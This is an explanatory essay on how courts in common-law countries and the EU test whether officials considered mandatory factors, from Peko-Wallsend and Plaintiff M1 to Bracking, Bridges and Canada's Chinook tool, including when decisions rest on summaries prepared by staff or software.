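# How administrative law checks that decision-makers considered what they had to consider

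## Judicial review and the factors a decision-maker must consider

Administrative law governs how ministers, agencies and other public bodies use the powers that legislatures give them. Much of it concerns decisions about particular people and projects, such as whether a migrant keeps a visa, a mining company loses access to a deposit, or an airport may build a runway. Statutes often name matters that the official must consider before deciding, and someone who loses by the decision can argue in court that the official left one out. Judges cannot observe the official's thinking, so courts in common-law countries have developed indirect tests of whether the official considered the matter. They developed these tests for human officials with paper files, but the same tests now apply where software has sorted the applications, summarised the evidence or drafted the reasons, and a human official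 remains legally responsible for the result.

The question arises only where the official has a choice. *Q2*, part of a guide for officials from New Zealand's government lawyers, Crown Law, distinguishes duties from discretions. A duty requires the official to act in one particular way, while a discretion allows a choice between several options, usually including not acting. A discretion may be worded without limits, but the official still has to use it consistently with the purpose of the statute that created it.

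Judicial review is a court's examination of whether a public body reached a decision lawfully. It does not assess whether the decision was a good one, though some statutes allow people to appeal on that ground. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review* explains that in England and Wales the judge looks at how the public body decided, does not substitute a different answer, and may leave the body free to make the same decision again if it does so lawfully. According to the Institute for Government's *Judicial review*, the court can declare the decision unlawful or quash it (cancel its legal effect), and the government sometimes has to decide again. A trader who overturns the refusal of a licence will therefore often get a new decision rather than the licence itself.

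Courts stop there because parliament gave the decision to someone else. *Judicial review of illegality and irrationality of administrative decisions in Australia* (Preston, 2006), a paper by the chief judge of New South Wales's environmental court, takes this explanation from Justice Brennan's judgment in a 1990 case in the High Court of Australia. When parliament gives a minister the power to choose, the wisdom of the choice (which lawyers call "the merits") is a matter for the minister, who answers for it politically. The court declares and enforces the legal limits of the power. Doing so may cure an injustice, but the court has no authority to cure injustices as such. Preston also quotes an English judge, Lord Hoffmann, who explained that courts are suited to deciding disputed legal rights because they are independent, while legislatures and ministers are suited to deciding policy and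 the allocation of money because they are elected.

Preston concedes that the boundary between legality and merits is porous, and warns that litigants will try to disguise an attack on the merits as a complaint about relevant factors. Almost any disappointment with a decision can be framed this way. For example, a neighbour who thinks the council cared too little about noise will say that it failed to consider noise. Courts have limited these complaints mainly by restricting which factors they can be about.

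### Three classes of factor

In *R (on the application of Friends of the Earth Ltd and others)* (2020), the UK Supreme Court's judgment on a third runway at Heathrow airport, Lords Hodge and Sales divided factors into three kinds, following a classification that the English appeal judge Simon Brown had set out in 1995. Mandatory factors are those that the statute requires the official to consider, expressly or by implication, and forbidden factors are those that it requires the official to leave out, also expressly or by implication. All other factors are permissible, and the official may decide whether to consider them.

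In a Hong Kong immigration case, the Director of Immigration ignored a relevant factor and relied on an irrelevant one in the same decision. According to CLIC's *Relevant considerations & irrelevant considerations*, a page for the general public, the Director refused employment visas to the backstage staff of an arts group. The Director ignored the importance of a trusted lighting and sound crew that had rehearsed with the performers, and counted the many unrelated crews available locally against the application. CLIC also states that officials must take into account all relevant factors. That is too strong as a statement of the law in Britain, Australia or New Zealand, where most of the things an official might think about are permissible considerations, which the official may take into account but need not.

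The court reads the statute to decide whether an official must consider a factor. This is easy when the statute says so expressly. Crown Law's *Q15* gives the example of New Zealand's Fisheries Act 1996, under which decision-makers "shall take into account" certain environmental principles. When the statute doesn't say, the court looks at its subject matter, scope and purpose and asks whether parliament must have meant the official to consider the factor. New Zealand's Court of Appeal held in 2015 that a prisoner's freedom of expression was an implied mandatory factor when prison authorities decided whether to let the media interview him.

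An official may come across a forbidden factor without wanting to. A New Zealand minister who refused consent for a marina lost in court after receiving irrelevant information on a site visit, even though the written decision said that the minister had disregarded it. Australian law sounds more relaxed. In a 1988 case that Preston quotes, Justice Burchett thought that an official may examine an irrelevant matter and then set it aside, provided that it does not affect the decision. The rule may well be the same in both countries, and the difference is whether the court believed that the official had set the matter aside.

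Preston concludes from the Australian cases that someone who complains that a decision-maker neglected a fact must show that the statute requires consideration in that much detail. A duty to consider "the environment", for instance, would not automatically include a duty to consider each species of beetle on the site. Much of the Heathrow litigation was about this question of detail.

### Factors that the statute does not name

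The leading test for implied mandatory factors comes from New Zealand. The government had made an order putting a smelter project under the "fast track" procedure of the National Development Act 1979. Objectors challenged the order in *CREEDNZ Inc v Governor-General* (summarised on lawreports.nz), arguing among other things that ministers had failed to consider relevant factors. In his 1981 judgment, Justice Cooke said that a court may strike down a decision on this ground only when the statute expressly or impliedly identifies the factor as one the authority is legally obliged to consider. It is not enough that the authority could properly have considered the factor, or that many people, including the judges, would have done so.

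Justice Cooke allowed one exception, for matters "so obviously material to a decision on a particular project" that the Act implicitly requires the authority to consider them directly.

The UK Supreme Court followed that approach but narrowed it slightly in the Heathrow case. In June 2018 the Transport Secretary had adopted a national policy statement that set the framework for any later application to build the runway. The Planning Act 2008 required the minister to have regard to the desirability of mitigating and adapting to climate change when adopting the statement. The Act did not mention the Paris Agreement, the climate treaty that the UK had ratified in November 2016. Friends of the Earth, a non-governmental organisation, and Plan B Earth, a climate charity, argued that the minister had unlawfully failed to take the treaty into account. The Court of Appeal agreed and declared that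 the policy statement had no legal effect, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision.

Climate change was plainly a mandatory factor. The treaty itself was only a permissible one, because parliament had not made it part of domestic law. Lords Hodge and Sales distinguished an official who never thinks of a permissible factor from one who thinks of it and gives it no weight. Both act lawfully unless their approach is irrational under the test from the *Wednesbury* case of 1948, meaning that no reasonable decision-maker could have taken it. Officials therefore have no duty to consider every conceivably relevant matter and consciously discount it.

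The British irrationality test differs slightly from Justice Cooke's. He treated a factor's obviousness as evidence of the Act's intention, and judges decide for themselves what an Act means. The irrationality test allows officials to reasonably disagree with judges about which factors matter. The two tests will usually give the same result, but the British one makes it clearer that the official's view prevails in close cases.

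On the facts, the minister was well within the margin. The people who drafted the policy statement for him had followed advice from the Committee on Climate Change, the independent expert body, that the UK's existing domestic targets could be compatible with the Paris Agreement. The statement also required any later runway application to be assessed against the targets in force at that time. The court expressly left open whether a minister who had never considered the Agreement would have acted unlawfully, saying the issue was not straightforward. The judgment is therefore weaker authority for overlooking a treaty than it may look. Its classification of treaty obligations also does not carry over easily to other jurisdictions. Crown Law's guide lists international obligations, human rights and the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi as three subjects that typically produce implied mandatory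 factors in New Zealand, whereas the British judges cited authority that an official does not act unlawfully merely by leaving an unincorporated treaty out of account.

### *Peko-Wallsend*

The best teaching case is *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd*, which the High Court of Australia decided in 1986. A note of the same name in that year's *Federal Law Review* sets out the facts. Aboriginal claimants sought land in the Alligator Rivers region of the Northern Territory, which holds the country's richest uranium deposits. Under a land rights Act of 1976, a commissioner held a public inquiry and reported on whether the land had traditional Aboriginal owners. The commissioner also had to comment on the detriment a grant might cause to others. The Minister then decided whether the land should go to a trust for the owners.

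The mining company Peko-Wallsend and its partners had found a rich deposit, Ranger 68, in the far eastern corner of an area known as the Barote block. Peko's witness at the inquiry was vague about the location and gave answers that suggested the deposit lay in the centre. The commissioner recommended a grant that included the eastern corner, and judged that the detriment to the company would be smaller because only its eastern prospects fell inside the grant. The traditional owners would be able to veto mining on the land, and Peko stood to lose the money it had spent expecting a lease.

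Peko now told the minister where the deposit really was and asked him to exclude that land from the grant. He granted the rest of the land but put off deciding on the Barote blocks. A second minister took over, and Peko contacted him as well. In March 1983 the government changed. The third minister's department gave him a summary of the land claims awaiting a decision, but it did not mention Ranger 68 or anything Peko had submitted since the inquiry. He relied on that summary when he approved the grant. The High Court held unanimously that the decision could not stand, even though Peko's own evasiveness had caused the original mistake.

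The judges first had to decide whether the minister was required to consider detriment, since the Act gave the duty of commenting on it to the commissioner. Justice Mason found the obligation in the structure of the Act. He reasoned that Parliament must have had the commissioner analyse detriment and bring it to the minister's attention so that the minister would take it into account. Chief Justice Gibbs agreed, although four years earlier he had thought that the minister could consider such comments or ignore them. Justice Brennan thought that a duty to consider detriment could arise even without the commissioner's role, because nobody should exercise a power without regard to the interests it is likely to affect.

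Justice Mason readily concluded that the minister's duty to consider detriment extended to the location of Ranger 68. A minister who must consider a factor must do so on the most current material available, so the minister had to consider a correction that bore on detriment. Justice Brennan was more cautious about private letters that arrive after a public inquiry has closed, and said that an official must not act on them until the other side has had a chance to reply. The department's failure to pass the correction on to the minister did not save the decision.

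Justice Mason's judgment is best known for five propositions about this ground of review. A court can intervene only if the official was required, not merely permitted, to consider the neglected factor. The statute determines which factors are mandatory, and if it confers the power in open-ended terms, any implied restriction must come from its subject matter, scope and purpose. Omitting a factor does not invalidate a decision if the factor was too insignificant to have affected it. The official generally decides how much weight to give each factor. These principles also bind ministers, although a minister may be entitled to consider broader policy.

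The proposition about insignificant factors needs an illustration, and the Federal Court of Australia's *Lu v Minister for Immigration & Multicultural & Indigenous Affairs* (2004) supplies one. A minister cancelled the visa of a man with convictions for armed robbery. The briefing paper also mentioned drug offences that he had committed in prison, and gave the sentences for them as nine months in total. In truth he had received fines in 1993 and three concurrent one-month terms in 1997, and the drug was cannabis, which the paper did not say. The government conceded that the man's criminal record was a mandatory factor. Justice Sackville accepted that a small slip about one sentence among many might leave a record properly considered. This error was larger, since it could have led the minister to think of heroin and of a likely reoffender, and the court set the cancellation aside by a majority.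 An official who considers a seriously wrong version of a mandatory factor has not considered it. (Exactly how likely an error must be to have changed the outcome is a question of materiality, on which Justice Mason's wording is ambiguous.)

The rule about weight does most to keep judges away from the merits. Once the minister in *Peko-Wallsend* had considered the company's loss, he could have decided that the traditional owners' claim mattered far more and signed the same grant. Justice Mason accepted that a court might step in where an official gave great weight to something trivial or none to something important, but he preferred to treat such a decision as one so unreasonable that no reasonable person could have made it. Crown Law's *Q16* adds two exceptions, where the official has promised to give a matter a certain weight and where the statute fixes the weight. For example, a Minnesota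 statute, quoted in a 2003 state court opinion on the legal site Justia, requires the commissioner reviewing a person's disqualification to give "preeminent weight" to the safety of the people whom that person would serve.

### An invented statute

A made-up licensing Act shows how much hangs on the sorting.

> *Street Stalls Act, section 3.* An officer may grant or refuse a licence for a street stall. In deciding, the officer must have regard to (a) the safety of people using the street, (b) access for disabled people, and (c) the effect of a refusal on the applicant's livelihood.

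Suppose an officer refuses a baker's application for a stall without considering how the refusal would affect the baker's income. The decision is unlawful unless considering that effect could have made no difference. Now suppose the officer considers all three listed matters but not whether a stall would liven up a dull street. Many people would count that in the baker's favour, but the Act does not mention it, nothing in a scheme about safety, access and livelihood makes it compulsory, and a reasonable officer could leave it out, so the refusal stands. The officer overlooked something that helped the baker in both cases, but the statute required the officer to consider it only in the first.

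If the officer considers the baker's livelihood but decides that it matters little compared with the danger at the junction, the baker has no case on this ground. If the officer refuses the licence because the baker campaigned against the mayor, the baker wins, since nothing in the purpose of the Act could make that relevant. A harder case is an officer who grants the licence without considering that contractors will dig up that stretch of pavement the following Monday. Even if the work endangers nobody and blocks nobody's way, and so falls outside the list, it is probably so obviously material that ignoring it would be irrational.

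The same exercise is useful to a council that buys software to prepare a one-page assessment of each application. If the page has boxes for safety and access but none for livelihood, every officer who decides on the page alone will unlawfully fail to consider livelihood in every application. The page can lawfully omit the liveliness of the street, because officers are not required to consider it.

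### Consideration and its traces

The failure to consider the deposit was easy to prove in *Peko-Wallsend* because the summary on which the minister acted left it out, so the minister could not have taken it into account. Proof is harder when the official was given the relevant fact. Judges cannot directly observe whether the official considered it, so they have to infer this from briefing papers, stated reasons and perhaps a witness statement written after the litigation began.

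The courts in the Heathrow case disagreed about whether the minister had asked himself if he could take the Paris Agreement into account. At first instance, his counsel had argued that the Planning Act obliged him to ignore treaties it did not mention and, in the alternative, that he had a choice and had exercised it lawfully. The Court of Appeal concluded that he had never asked himself the question. Lords Hodge and Sales said he "certainly" had, and that a barrister's submission about the law is not evidence of what the client thought. Their finding rested partly on the text of the policy statement but largely on the accounts of two people who had worked on it for him.

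One response, which the Minnesota court adopted, is to require the agency both to consider the factors in the statute and to indicate that it has done so. That gives judges something to read, but a written assurance proves little by itself, as the minister in the marina case found. Officials have always been able to write that they considered everything when they did not, and drafting software can now produce a fluent paragraph on every factor before the official has read the file.

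## How much attention counts as consideration

An official can mention a mandatory factor and still give it too little thought. Courts and legislatures describe the attention they expect in several ways, roughly from weak to strong. The invented Street Stalls Act, which requires an officer to consider safety, disabled access and the applicant's livelihood, helps to show the differences.

Mere awareness is the weakest level of attention. An officer reads in an application that a baker's shop is losing money but does nothing with the knowledge. This is never enough when livelihood is a mandatory factor. Some officials lack even this awareness, as in *Peko-Wallsend*, where the department's summary left out the deposit.

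To *have regard* to livelihood, the officer must, in making the decision, think about what a refusal would do to the baker and give that as much or as little weight as seems right. An officer who knows about the losses but considers only the danger of the junction has not had regard to livelihood.

*Due regard* requires the decision-maker to focus consciously on the aim named in the statute and properly understand how the decision would affect it. If the Act required due regard to disabled access, an officer who wrote "no access issues" without finding out how wide the pavement was would breach that duty.

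The requirement of *proper, genuine and realistic consideration* comes from *Khan v Minister for Immigration and Ethnic Affairs*, which Justice Gummow decided in the Federal Court of Australia in 1987. The official must look at the merits of the particular case and be ready to depart from policy when the case warrants it. An officer who refuses every application for a stall near a junction, and adds a stock sentence about the applicant's circumstances, does not meet this requirement.

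The standard of an *active intellectual process*, an expression that grew out of *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), requires the decision-maker to engage with the argument itself. An officer fails this standard if they accurately record a baker's claim that a refusal will close the shop and write "noted", but never form a view on whether the claim is true or how much it matters.

The order is approximate. The two Australian phrases are judges' glosses on a plain duty to consider, and judges often treat them as equivalent. Due regard can be the most demanding of the five, because it may require officials to find information that nobody has given them.

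### From *Khan* to *Plaintiff M1*

Justice Gummow was concerned with officials who applied policy mechanically. Later judges used his formula much more widely, especially in migration cases. The High Court of Australia's *Plaintiff M1/2021 v Minister for Home Affairs* (2022) settled how much these formulas require.

The plaintiff left what is now South Sudan as a child and came to Australia in 2006, aged 19, on a humanitarian visa. In 2017 a court sentenced him to twelve months in prison for two assaults, which obliged the government to cancel the visa. The Migration Act allowed him to make representations, and the minister could restore the visa if there was "another reason" to do so. He wrote repeatedly that his tribe's enemies had killed his father and would kill him too. He also mentioned non-refoulement, the obligation not to send people to places where they face certain kinds of serious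 harm.

A delegate, an official deciding on the minister's behalf, turned him down in August 2018. The delegate noted the claims of capture, torture and death but thought it unnecessary to decide whether Australia owed him non-refoulement obligations, because officials would assess that question if he applied for a protection visa, a separate visa for refugees and others at risk. The delegate accepted only one thing about the danger, that he "would face hardship arising from tribal conflicts".

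The Federal Court had often found this kind of postponement unlawful. Honnery's *Justice deferred* says the court held in *Ali v Minister for Home Affairs* (2020) that the government could not "carve off" non-refoulement for possible examination later. The minister asked the High Court to disapprove 24 such decisions.

Chief Justice Kiefel and Justices Keane, Gordon and Steward largely agreed with the minister, and Justice Gageler did not disagree with their reasoning. The four judges held that the delegate had to "read, identify, understand and evaluate" the representations. An official must think about the facts and arguments and understand who is making them, and may then sift them and decide their weight. The effort required depends on the length, clarity and relevance of the representations. The official need not treat every statement as a mandatory factor or make a finding of fact on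 every claim. A court may still intervene if the official overlooked or misunderstood a substantial and clearly articulated argument.

On this view, the delegate could defer the question of whether Australia owed the man non-refoulement obligations in the form that the Migration Act gives them. Parliament had created the protection visa to deal with such claims, so it was rational to leave the question to that process. International obligations that parliament had not enacted were not mandatory factors, just as the Paris Agreement was not one in the Heathrow case. But when someone relies on the danger itself as a reason to restore a visa, the official may have to consider the facts of that danger at once, whatever their legal label. The majority thought the delegate had done so in the sentence about hardship.

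Justice Edelman dissented because he thought the delegate had not properly considered the claims. He wrote that, on the minister's argument, the delegate had "considered" the claims "by reaching a considered view not to consider them". He reasoned that parliament must intend officials to act reasonably when they perform a duty to consider, and that "active intellectual process" was just a way of applying that requirement. The delegate had written fewer words about hardship than about how long the man had been a meat worker. Justice Edelman did not accept that a later application was a reason to pass over the danger now, since that application might fail because of the man's criminal record, however great the danger was.

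Justice Gleeson also dissented. She noticed that other visa decisions of the period contained very similar language about hardship. She accepted that officials may use templates, but this one did not address what the man had said. The delegate had also recorded the man's claim as being that he "might" be killed, when he had said that he would be.

The judges disagreed less about the standard than about the result. They all accepted that the delegate had to consider the representations, and the majority's word "evaluate" sounds demanding. But it is hard to see how the word "hardship" shows that the delegate evaluated a man's claim that he would be killed. Later events favour the dissenters. In 2020 another delegate accepted that the man faced a real chance of extortion, kidnapping and possibly death, but still refused him a protection visa because of his conviction and the danger he was thought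 to pose to the community. Honnery, who practises migration law, counted at least 215 people who had applied for protection visas since 2015 after failing to get a cancelled visa restored. According to the department's logs, none had received one. Honnery adds that an official deciding whether to restore a visa may give weight to even a small risk of harm, whereas an applicant for a protection visa either meets the criteria or does not.

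### What the minister knew in *Bracking*

In Britain, Parliament set the higher standard. The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between people who share a characteristic such as disability, race or sex and people who do not.

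The leading case, *Bracking* (2013), concerned the Independent Living Fund, a government-funded trust that helped about 18,000 severely disabled people pay for personal assistants, which enabled many of them to live at home, study or work. In December 2012 the Minister for Disabled People decided to close the fund and pass the money to local authorities in England and to the Scottish and Welsh governments.

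*Stuart Bracking & Ors v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2017), a summary by CASCAIDr, an organisation that advises on social care law, describes a minister who took care over her decision. She had received at least three briefings, a draft equality impact assessment and an analysis of the consultation responses. She had also refused to agree to the policy until she got assurances about guidance for the transition. The first judge thought this was enough, but the Court of Appeal disagreed and quashed the decision.

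All three appeal judges found no evidence that anyone had drawn the Minister for Disabled People's attention to what the Act required, in particular the need to advance equality of opportunity. A vague awareness that she owed legal duties to disabled people was not enough. The judges disagreed about whether she had understood the consequences, as the High Court explained in a later challenge, *Aspinall, Pepper & Ors v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2014). Lords Justices McCombe and Kitchin wanted evidence that she had, and thought that her papers did not convey how many people might lose the ability to live independently. Officials had not shown her the local authorities' own warning that funding would inevitably fall. Lord Justice Elias called the impact assessment "Panglossian", but would have inferred from her role and her meetings with many of the affected groups that she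 knew what was at stake.

Lord Justice McCombe also drew together principles from earlier cases, which CASCAIDr and the barristers of Garden Court Chambers summarise. The main ones are these:

- The decision-maker must know about the duty when making the decision, and must assess the risk and extent of any harm before adopting the policy. A later attempt to justify the decision does not repair the omission.
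- The duty is personal, so a minister cannot rely on what officials knew but did not pass on.
- The decision-maker must perform it "in substance, with rigour, and with an open mind", and not by ticking boxes. There is no need to cite the Act, though doing so leaves less to argue about.
- The duty continues after the decision.
- Public bodies should keep a record showing that they considered the equality aims conscientiously.

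Another principle is that advisers must not simply tell ministers what they want to hear. The case digest *Bracking and Others v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* records that advisers must be "rigorous in both enquiring and reporting".

A new minister reconsidered the closure over three and a half months, and the contrast with the first decision shows what the court had found missing. This time officials showed him users' own words, including one person's fear of becoming "a prisoner in my own home". Their first draft advised that closure was very likely to negatively affect "a significant number" of users. A week later they wrote that most users would probably have their funding reduced or changed. The minister asked whether the government could prevent the money from being spent on other local services. He paused the process because he was worried about the lack of evidence, and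 dropped the idea of a pilot only after officials explained how little it would reveal. In March 2014 he still decided to close the fund.

The claimants argued that the minister still needed an estimate of how many people would be worse off, and by how much. Justice Andrews disagreed, holding that *Bracking* required him to appreciate the gravity of the impact and that he had done so. The claim failed and the fund closed in June 2015. But she also rejected the government's argument that a minister complies by reasonably believing that the available information is sufficient, holding that the court decides for itself whether it was.

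### Inquiring into the tool

Six years later, a police force breached the same duty to be properly informed because it knew too little about its own software. The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors Press Summary* (2020) describes the software, AFR Locate, which compared faces from live cameras with a watchlist of typically 400 to 800 people. South Wales Police used it on about 50 occasions between 2017 and 2019 and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. When the software reported a match, an officer compared the two images before anyone approached the person. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had been near the cameras twice, argued among other things that the force had never properly considered whether the software made more mistakes with women and people from ethnic minorities.

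The lower court saw "an air of unreality" in that argument because nobody had shown that the software was biased, and the force had no particular reason to suspect it in April 2017, when it assessed the equality impact of the trial. The three Court of Appeal judges in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020) unanimously disagreed. They said that asking for proof of bias first put the cart before the horse, since Parliament had imposed the duty so that public authorities would not inadvertently overlook information they ought to take into account. The force therefore had to take reasonable steps to find out what it did not yet know.

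The police argued that they had met the duty because an officer checked every match. The judges disagreed because the duty concerns the process an authority follows, and the force had not obtained information about possible bias in the software. They also noted that people make mistakes when they identify faces, which is why judges in criminal trials warn juries about identification evidence.

The force also had statistics from a constable who had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false, and saw no sign of bias. White people accounted for 98.5% of the false alerts and 98% of the correct ones. The Court of Appeal pointed out that these figures covered only people who had triggered an alert. Measuring bias also requires knowing who walked past without triggering an alert, and the system deleted those faces almost immediately.

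On the constable's figures, about 205 of the false alerts involved white people and three involved others. Suppose that 200,000 white people and 1,000 others had passed the cameras. The rate of false alerts would then be about 0.1% for white people and 0.3% for others. If 10,000 others had passed instead, their rate would be 0.03%, lower than the rate for white people. The constable's percentages would be the same in both cases, so they do not show which group had the higher rate.

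Deleting the faces protected people's privacy, and the judges accepted that the force could not recover the missing data. But the software might still have a built-in bias, and somebody needed to test for it. The manufacturer had declined to disclose its details, citing commercial confidentiality. The Court of Appeal found the refusal understandable, but held that it did not enable the force to perform its own duty, which it could not delegate. The force had never satisfied itself about bias, either directly or through independent verification.

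Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, read *Bridges* as a case about how to divide the burden of testing a government algorithm between the government and the person it affects. The person in the crowd is badly placed to test it, having no access to the software and often no idea that it has made an error. *Bridges* puts the initial burden on the authority that chose the tool. A council that buys software to summarise housing applications would be in much the same position. If there is a real possibility that the software leaves out more of what people write in imperfect English, the council has to make reasonable enquiries about the summaries, because an officer's signature on each decision will not show that it had due regard to race.

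The ruling rests on the equality duty, and an ordinary statutory instruction to "have regard" to something may not require any investigation of software. The judges did not prescribe a test or an acceptable error rate. They also noted that there was no clear evidence that AFR Locate was biased. The force broke the law by failing to investigate whether it was, even though an investigation might have found no bias.

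### The European duty of careful examination

European Union law reaches a similar result without an equality statute. In *Technische Universität München* (case C-269/90, decided in 1991), a university sought relief from customs duty on a Japanese electron microscope it had imported. The relief was available only if no manufacturer in the European Community made an equivalent instrument. The European Commission, advised by a group of experts, decided that one did.

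The Court of Justice held that an institution with discretion over a complex technical question must carefully and impartially examine all the relevant aspects of the individual case, hear the person concerned, and give adequate reasons. The Commission admitted that it always followed the group's opinions because it had no other source of information. But nothing showed that the group's members knew enough about chemistry, biology and geography to judge what the university needed, or had consulted people who did. The court declared the Commission's decision invalid.

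The Commission erred by depending entirely on advice whose quality it could not judge. The same criticism applies to an agency that always follows a model's assessment and cannot say whether the model is competent on the question.

### The merits objection

The European judges insisted on careful examination because they would not redo the technical assessment themselves. Critics of the stronger Australian formulas fear that judges will use them to redo the official's assessment. In *Ayoub* (2015) the Federal Court of Australia repeated an earlier warning that such formulas risk becoming "a kind of general warrant", and the majority in *Plaintiff M1* adopted it. A general warrant was an open-ended authority to search, and the analogy is a good one because there is no agreed measure of how genuine an official's thinking was. A judge who believes that a factor deserved great weight, and sees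 that it received almost none, can easily conclude that the official did not really consider it. The law leaves weight to the official, so the judge would then be reviewing the merits of the decision indirectly.

Justice Edelman's comparison of word counts is open to criticism because an official might think hard about a claim, decide that the danger to the public outweighs it, and say so in a line. It is implausible that this delegate did so, but length alone cannot rule it out. British judges have similar worries about the equality duty. In passages that the English High Court quotes in *Aspinall*, they warn courts not to "micro-manage" the exercise and say that public bodies need not analyse their duties as a senior barrister would in court.

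The reply is that a weaker test would let officials comply by reciting what they had to consider. If courts had to accept such statements, an official could satisfy any statute by copying out its list of factors. The delegate in *Plaintiff M1* also wrote that they had "considered all relevant matters", but Justice Gleeson would not accept this assurance because it showed nothing about how the delegate had assessed the claims.

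Both sides have a point, but the objection is much weaker if judges ask only questions they can answer without a view on the outcome, such as whether the official described the claim correctly, whether the findings respond to it, and whether the official had the necessary information. If the delegate had written, "I accept that he will probably be killed, and I refuse because the danger to the public is greater," a judge might find that appalling but could not say that the delegate had failed to consider the claim. The judge would need another ground, such as irrationality, to set the decision aside. *Aspinall* is a real example, since the minister knew about the users' fears when he closed the fund, and the court did not interfere.

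The majority in *Plaintiff M1* said that a decision-maker must read, identify, understand and evaluate the representations. Courts can check at least part of this from the documents, which usually show whether an official identified and understood a claim. Evaluation is harder to verify, and the judges disagreed about the delegate's evaluation. This difficulty will matter more as officials use software that can accurately identify and restate an applicant's claims, because an accurate restatement will then be weaker evidence that the official thought about them.

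## Deciding on summaries prepared by staff or software

The majority in *Plaintiff M1* listed reading first among the things an official must do with a person's representations. But ministers and agency heads seldom read the whole file before they decide. Usually someone else reads it and tells them what it contains. Courts accepted this practice long ago, within limits, and software that summarises files now raises the same questions about when officials may rely on a summary.

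### The one who decides

The leading American case, *Morgan v. United States* (1936), arose from a dispute about fees at the Kansas City stockyards. The Packers and Stockyards Act allowed the Secretary of Agriculture to set the maximum rates that market agencies could charge for selling livestock, but only after a full hearing. The agencies alleged that the Secretary had made his order without hearing or reading any of the evidence or argument, and that he knew of the case only from talking to his department's employees. The trial court struck out these allegations, but the U.S. Supreme Court restored them. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear," and that the Secretary's own statement that he had followed the procedure did not settle whether he had.

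Hughes used "hear" to mean something close to "consider". An examiner could take the evidence, and competent subordinates could sift and analyse it, but the officer who made the findings had to weigh the evidence that justified them. An official who knew nothing of the evidence could not decide the case just because another official had considered it.

The case returned two years later as the second *Morgan v. United States* (1938). The Secretary had by then testified that he dipped into the record of more than 10,000 pages to get its drift, read the agencies' written arguments and talked to his staff. The court held the order void because the agencies had not had a full hearing, not because of how little of the record he had read. Officials who had argued the government's side had drafted the findings in private, and the agencies never had a chance to answer them. The Secretary could therefore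 rely heavily on his staff, but the people affected needed a chance to correct what the staff proposed.

In Britain, someone other than the person named in the statute often makes the decision. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), an official requisitioned a food company's factory during the war under a power that regulations gave to a minister. The company objected that the minister had never considered the matter. The Court of Appeal replied that officials normally exercise ministers' powers for them, that an official's decision is constitutionally the minister's own, and that the minister answers for it to Parliament. Lord Greene added that "public business could not be carried on" otherwise.

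Some statutes exclude the *Carltona* rule. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from internment in the 1970s, because the legislation required the Secretary of State to consider each detention order personally and he had not considered Adams's. Where the rule applies, the official who takes the decision must know what the minister would have had to know.

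*Carltona* probably does not let software decide for a minister, since Lord Greene's reasoning depended on responsible officials whom the minister could choose and supervise. The Social Security Act 1998 expressly allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation, which suggests that Parliament thought computers needed separate authority. Without a provision like that, it is safer to assume that a human official decides and the software only helps.

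### When a summary is enough

*Tickner v Chapman* (1995) is the Australian case behind the phrase "active intellectual process". A group of Ngarrindjeri women objected to a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia because it would harm a place of spiritual importance to women. Some of their material reached the Minister for Aboriginal Affairs in sealed envelopes that only women were supposed to read. He respected the restriction, left the envelopes to a female adviser, and banned the bridge for 25 years. The Federal Court held the ban invalid because the statute required the minister himself to consider the representations, and he did not know what was in the envelopes. The judges accepted that staff could sort and summarise a mass of representations for a minister, provided that the minister ended up knowing their substance.

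In *National Association of Health Stores v Department of Health* (2005), the British government argued that a minister is taken to know whatever his officials know. A minister had banned kava-kava, a herbal remedy that regulators had linked to liver damage, and the association complained that officials had not told him about the standing of an expert who opposed the ban. Lord Justice Sedley rejected the government's argument as "antithetical to good government", since it would allow ministers to decide matters they knew nothing about as long as an official was well informed. The association still lost, because the minister could lawfully decide without knowing about the expert's standing.

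American judges have been more willing to trust summaries. In *National Small Shipments Traffic Conference v ICC* (1984), groups of freight customers complained that Interstate Commerce Commission members had relied on a staff digest of the public's comments on a proposed rule. The federal appeals court in Washington said that commissioners may do so, but that relying on a "severely skewed" summary would not meet their duty to consider the comments, whether the staff had skewed it on purpose or by accident. The challengers had not shown that the digest was that distorted.

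The common test is whether the summary gave the decision-maker a fair account of every mandatory factor, so a summary can be short. The department's paper in *Peko-Wallsend* failed the test because it omitted a fact that bore on a mandatory factor, while the kava-kava briefing passed although it was incomplete. A summary can also fail by mentioning a factor but describing it unfairly. Suppose the baker in the invented Street Stalls Act writes that without a stall the shop will close by Christmas, and the clerk's summary reads "applicant cites commercial benefits". The summary touches on the baker's livelihood but omits the threatened closure, which steers the officer towards the wrong answer.

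The test is the same whether a person or a program wrote the summary. If a minister does not know a fact merely because an official knows it, then an officer does not know a fact merely because a program processed the document containing it. But an officer can ask a human assistant what they left out and why, and the assistant often remembers, while finding out what a program left out generally requires going back to the document.

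### What applicants had to prove about Chinook

Canadian visa officers use Chinook, a tool built on Microsoft Excel, to view applicants' details in a convenient form and prepare reasons. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reports that the immigration department says Chinook contains no AI and makes no recommendations. But rejected applicants have argued that officers who use it do not really consider their files.

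The first arguments against using software were too general. In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man argued that AI had decided to refuse his work permit. Justice Brown found that a visa officer had made the decision, and added that the reasonableness of a decision does not depend on whether anyone used AI. In *Raja* (2023), the applicant argued that Chinook made the process unfair because it extracted information and generated notes faster than a traditional review. Justice Ahmed rejected this argument for lack of evidence that the tool had caused the officer to miss an important consideration or had denied the man his right to have his case heard.

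Other applicants won by comparing what they had sent with what the officer wrote. In *Safarian* (2023), a study permit case, the officer's notes were largely stock wording that seemed to come from Chinook. Justice Grammond did not object to stock wording if the court could still see that the officer had thought about the facts, but he found these reasons illogical. In *Khosravi* (2023), he set aside another refusal because the officer had not responded to a woman's detailed explanation of her study plan and change of career. He warned that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application, though he did not find that Chinook had caused the omission.

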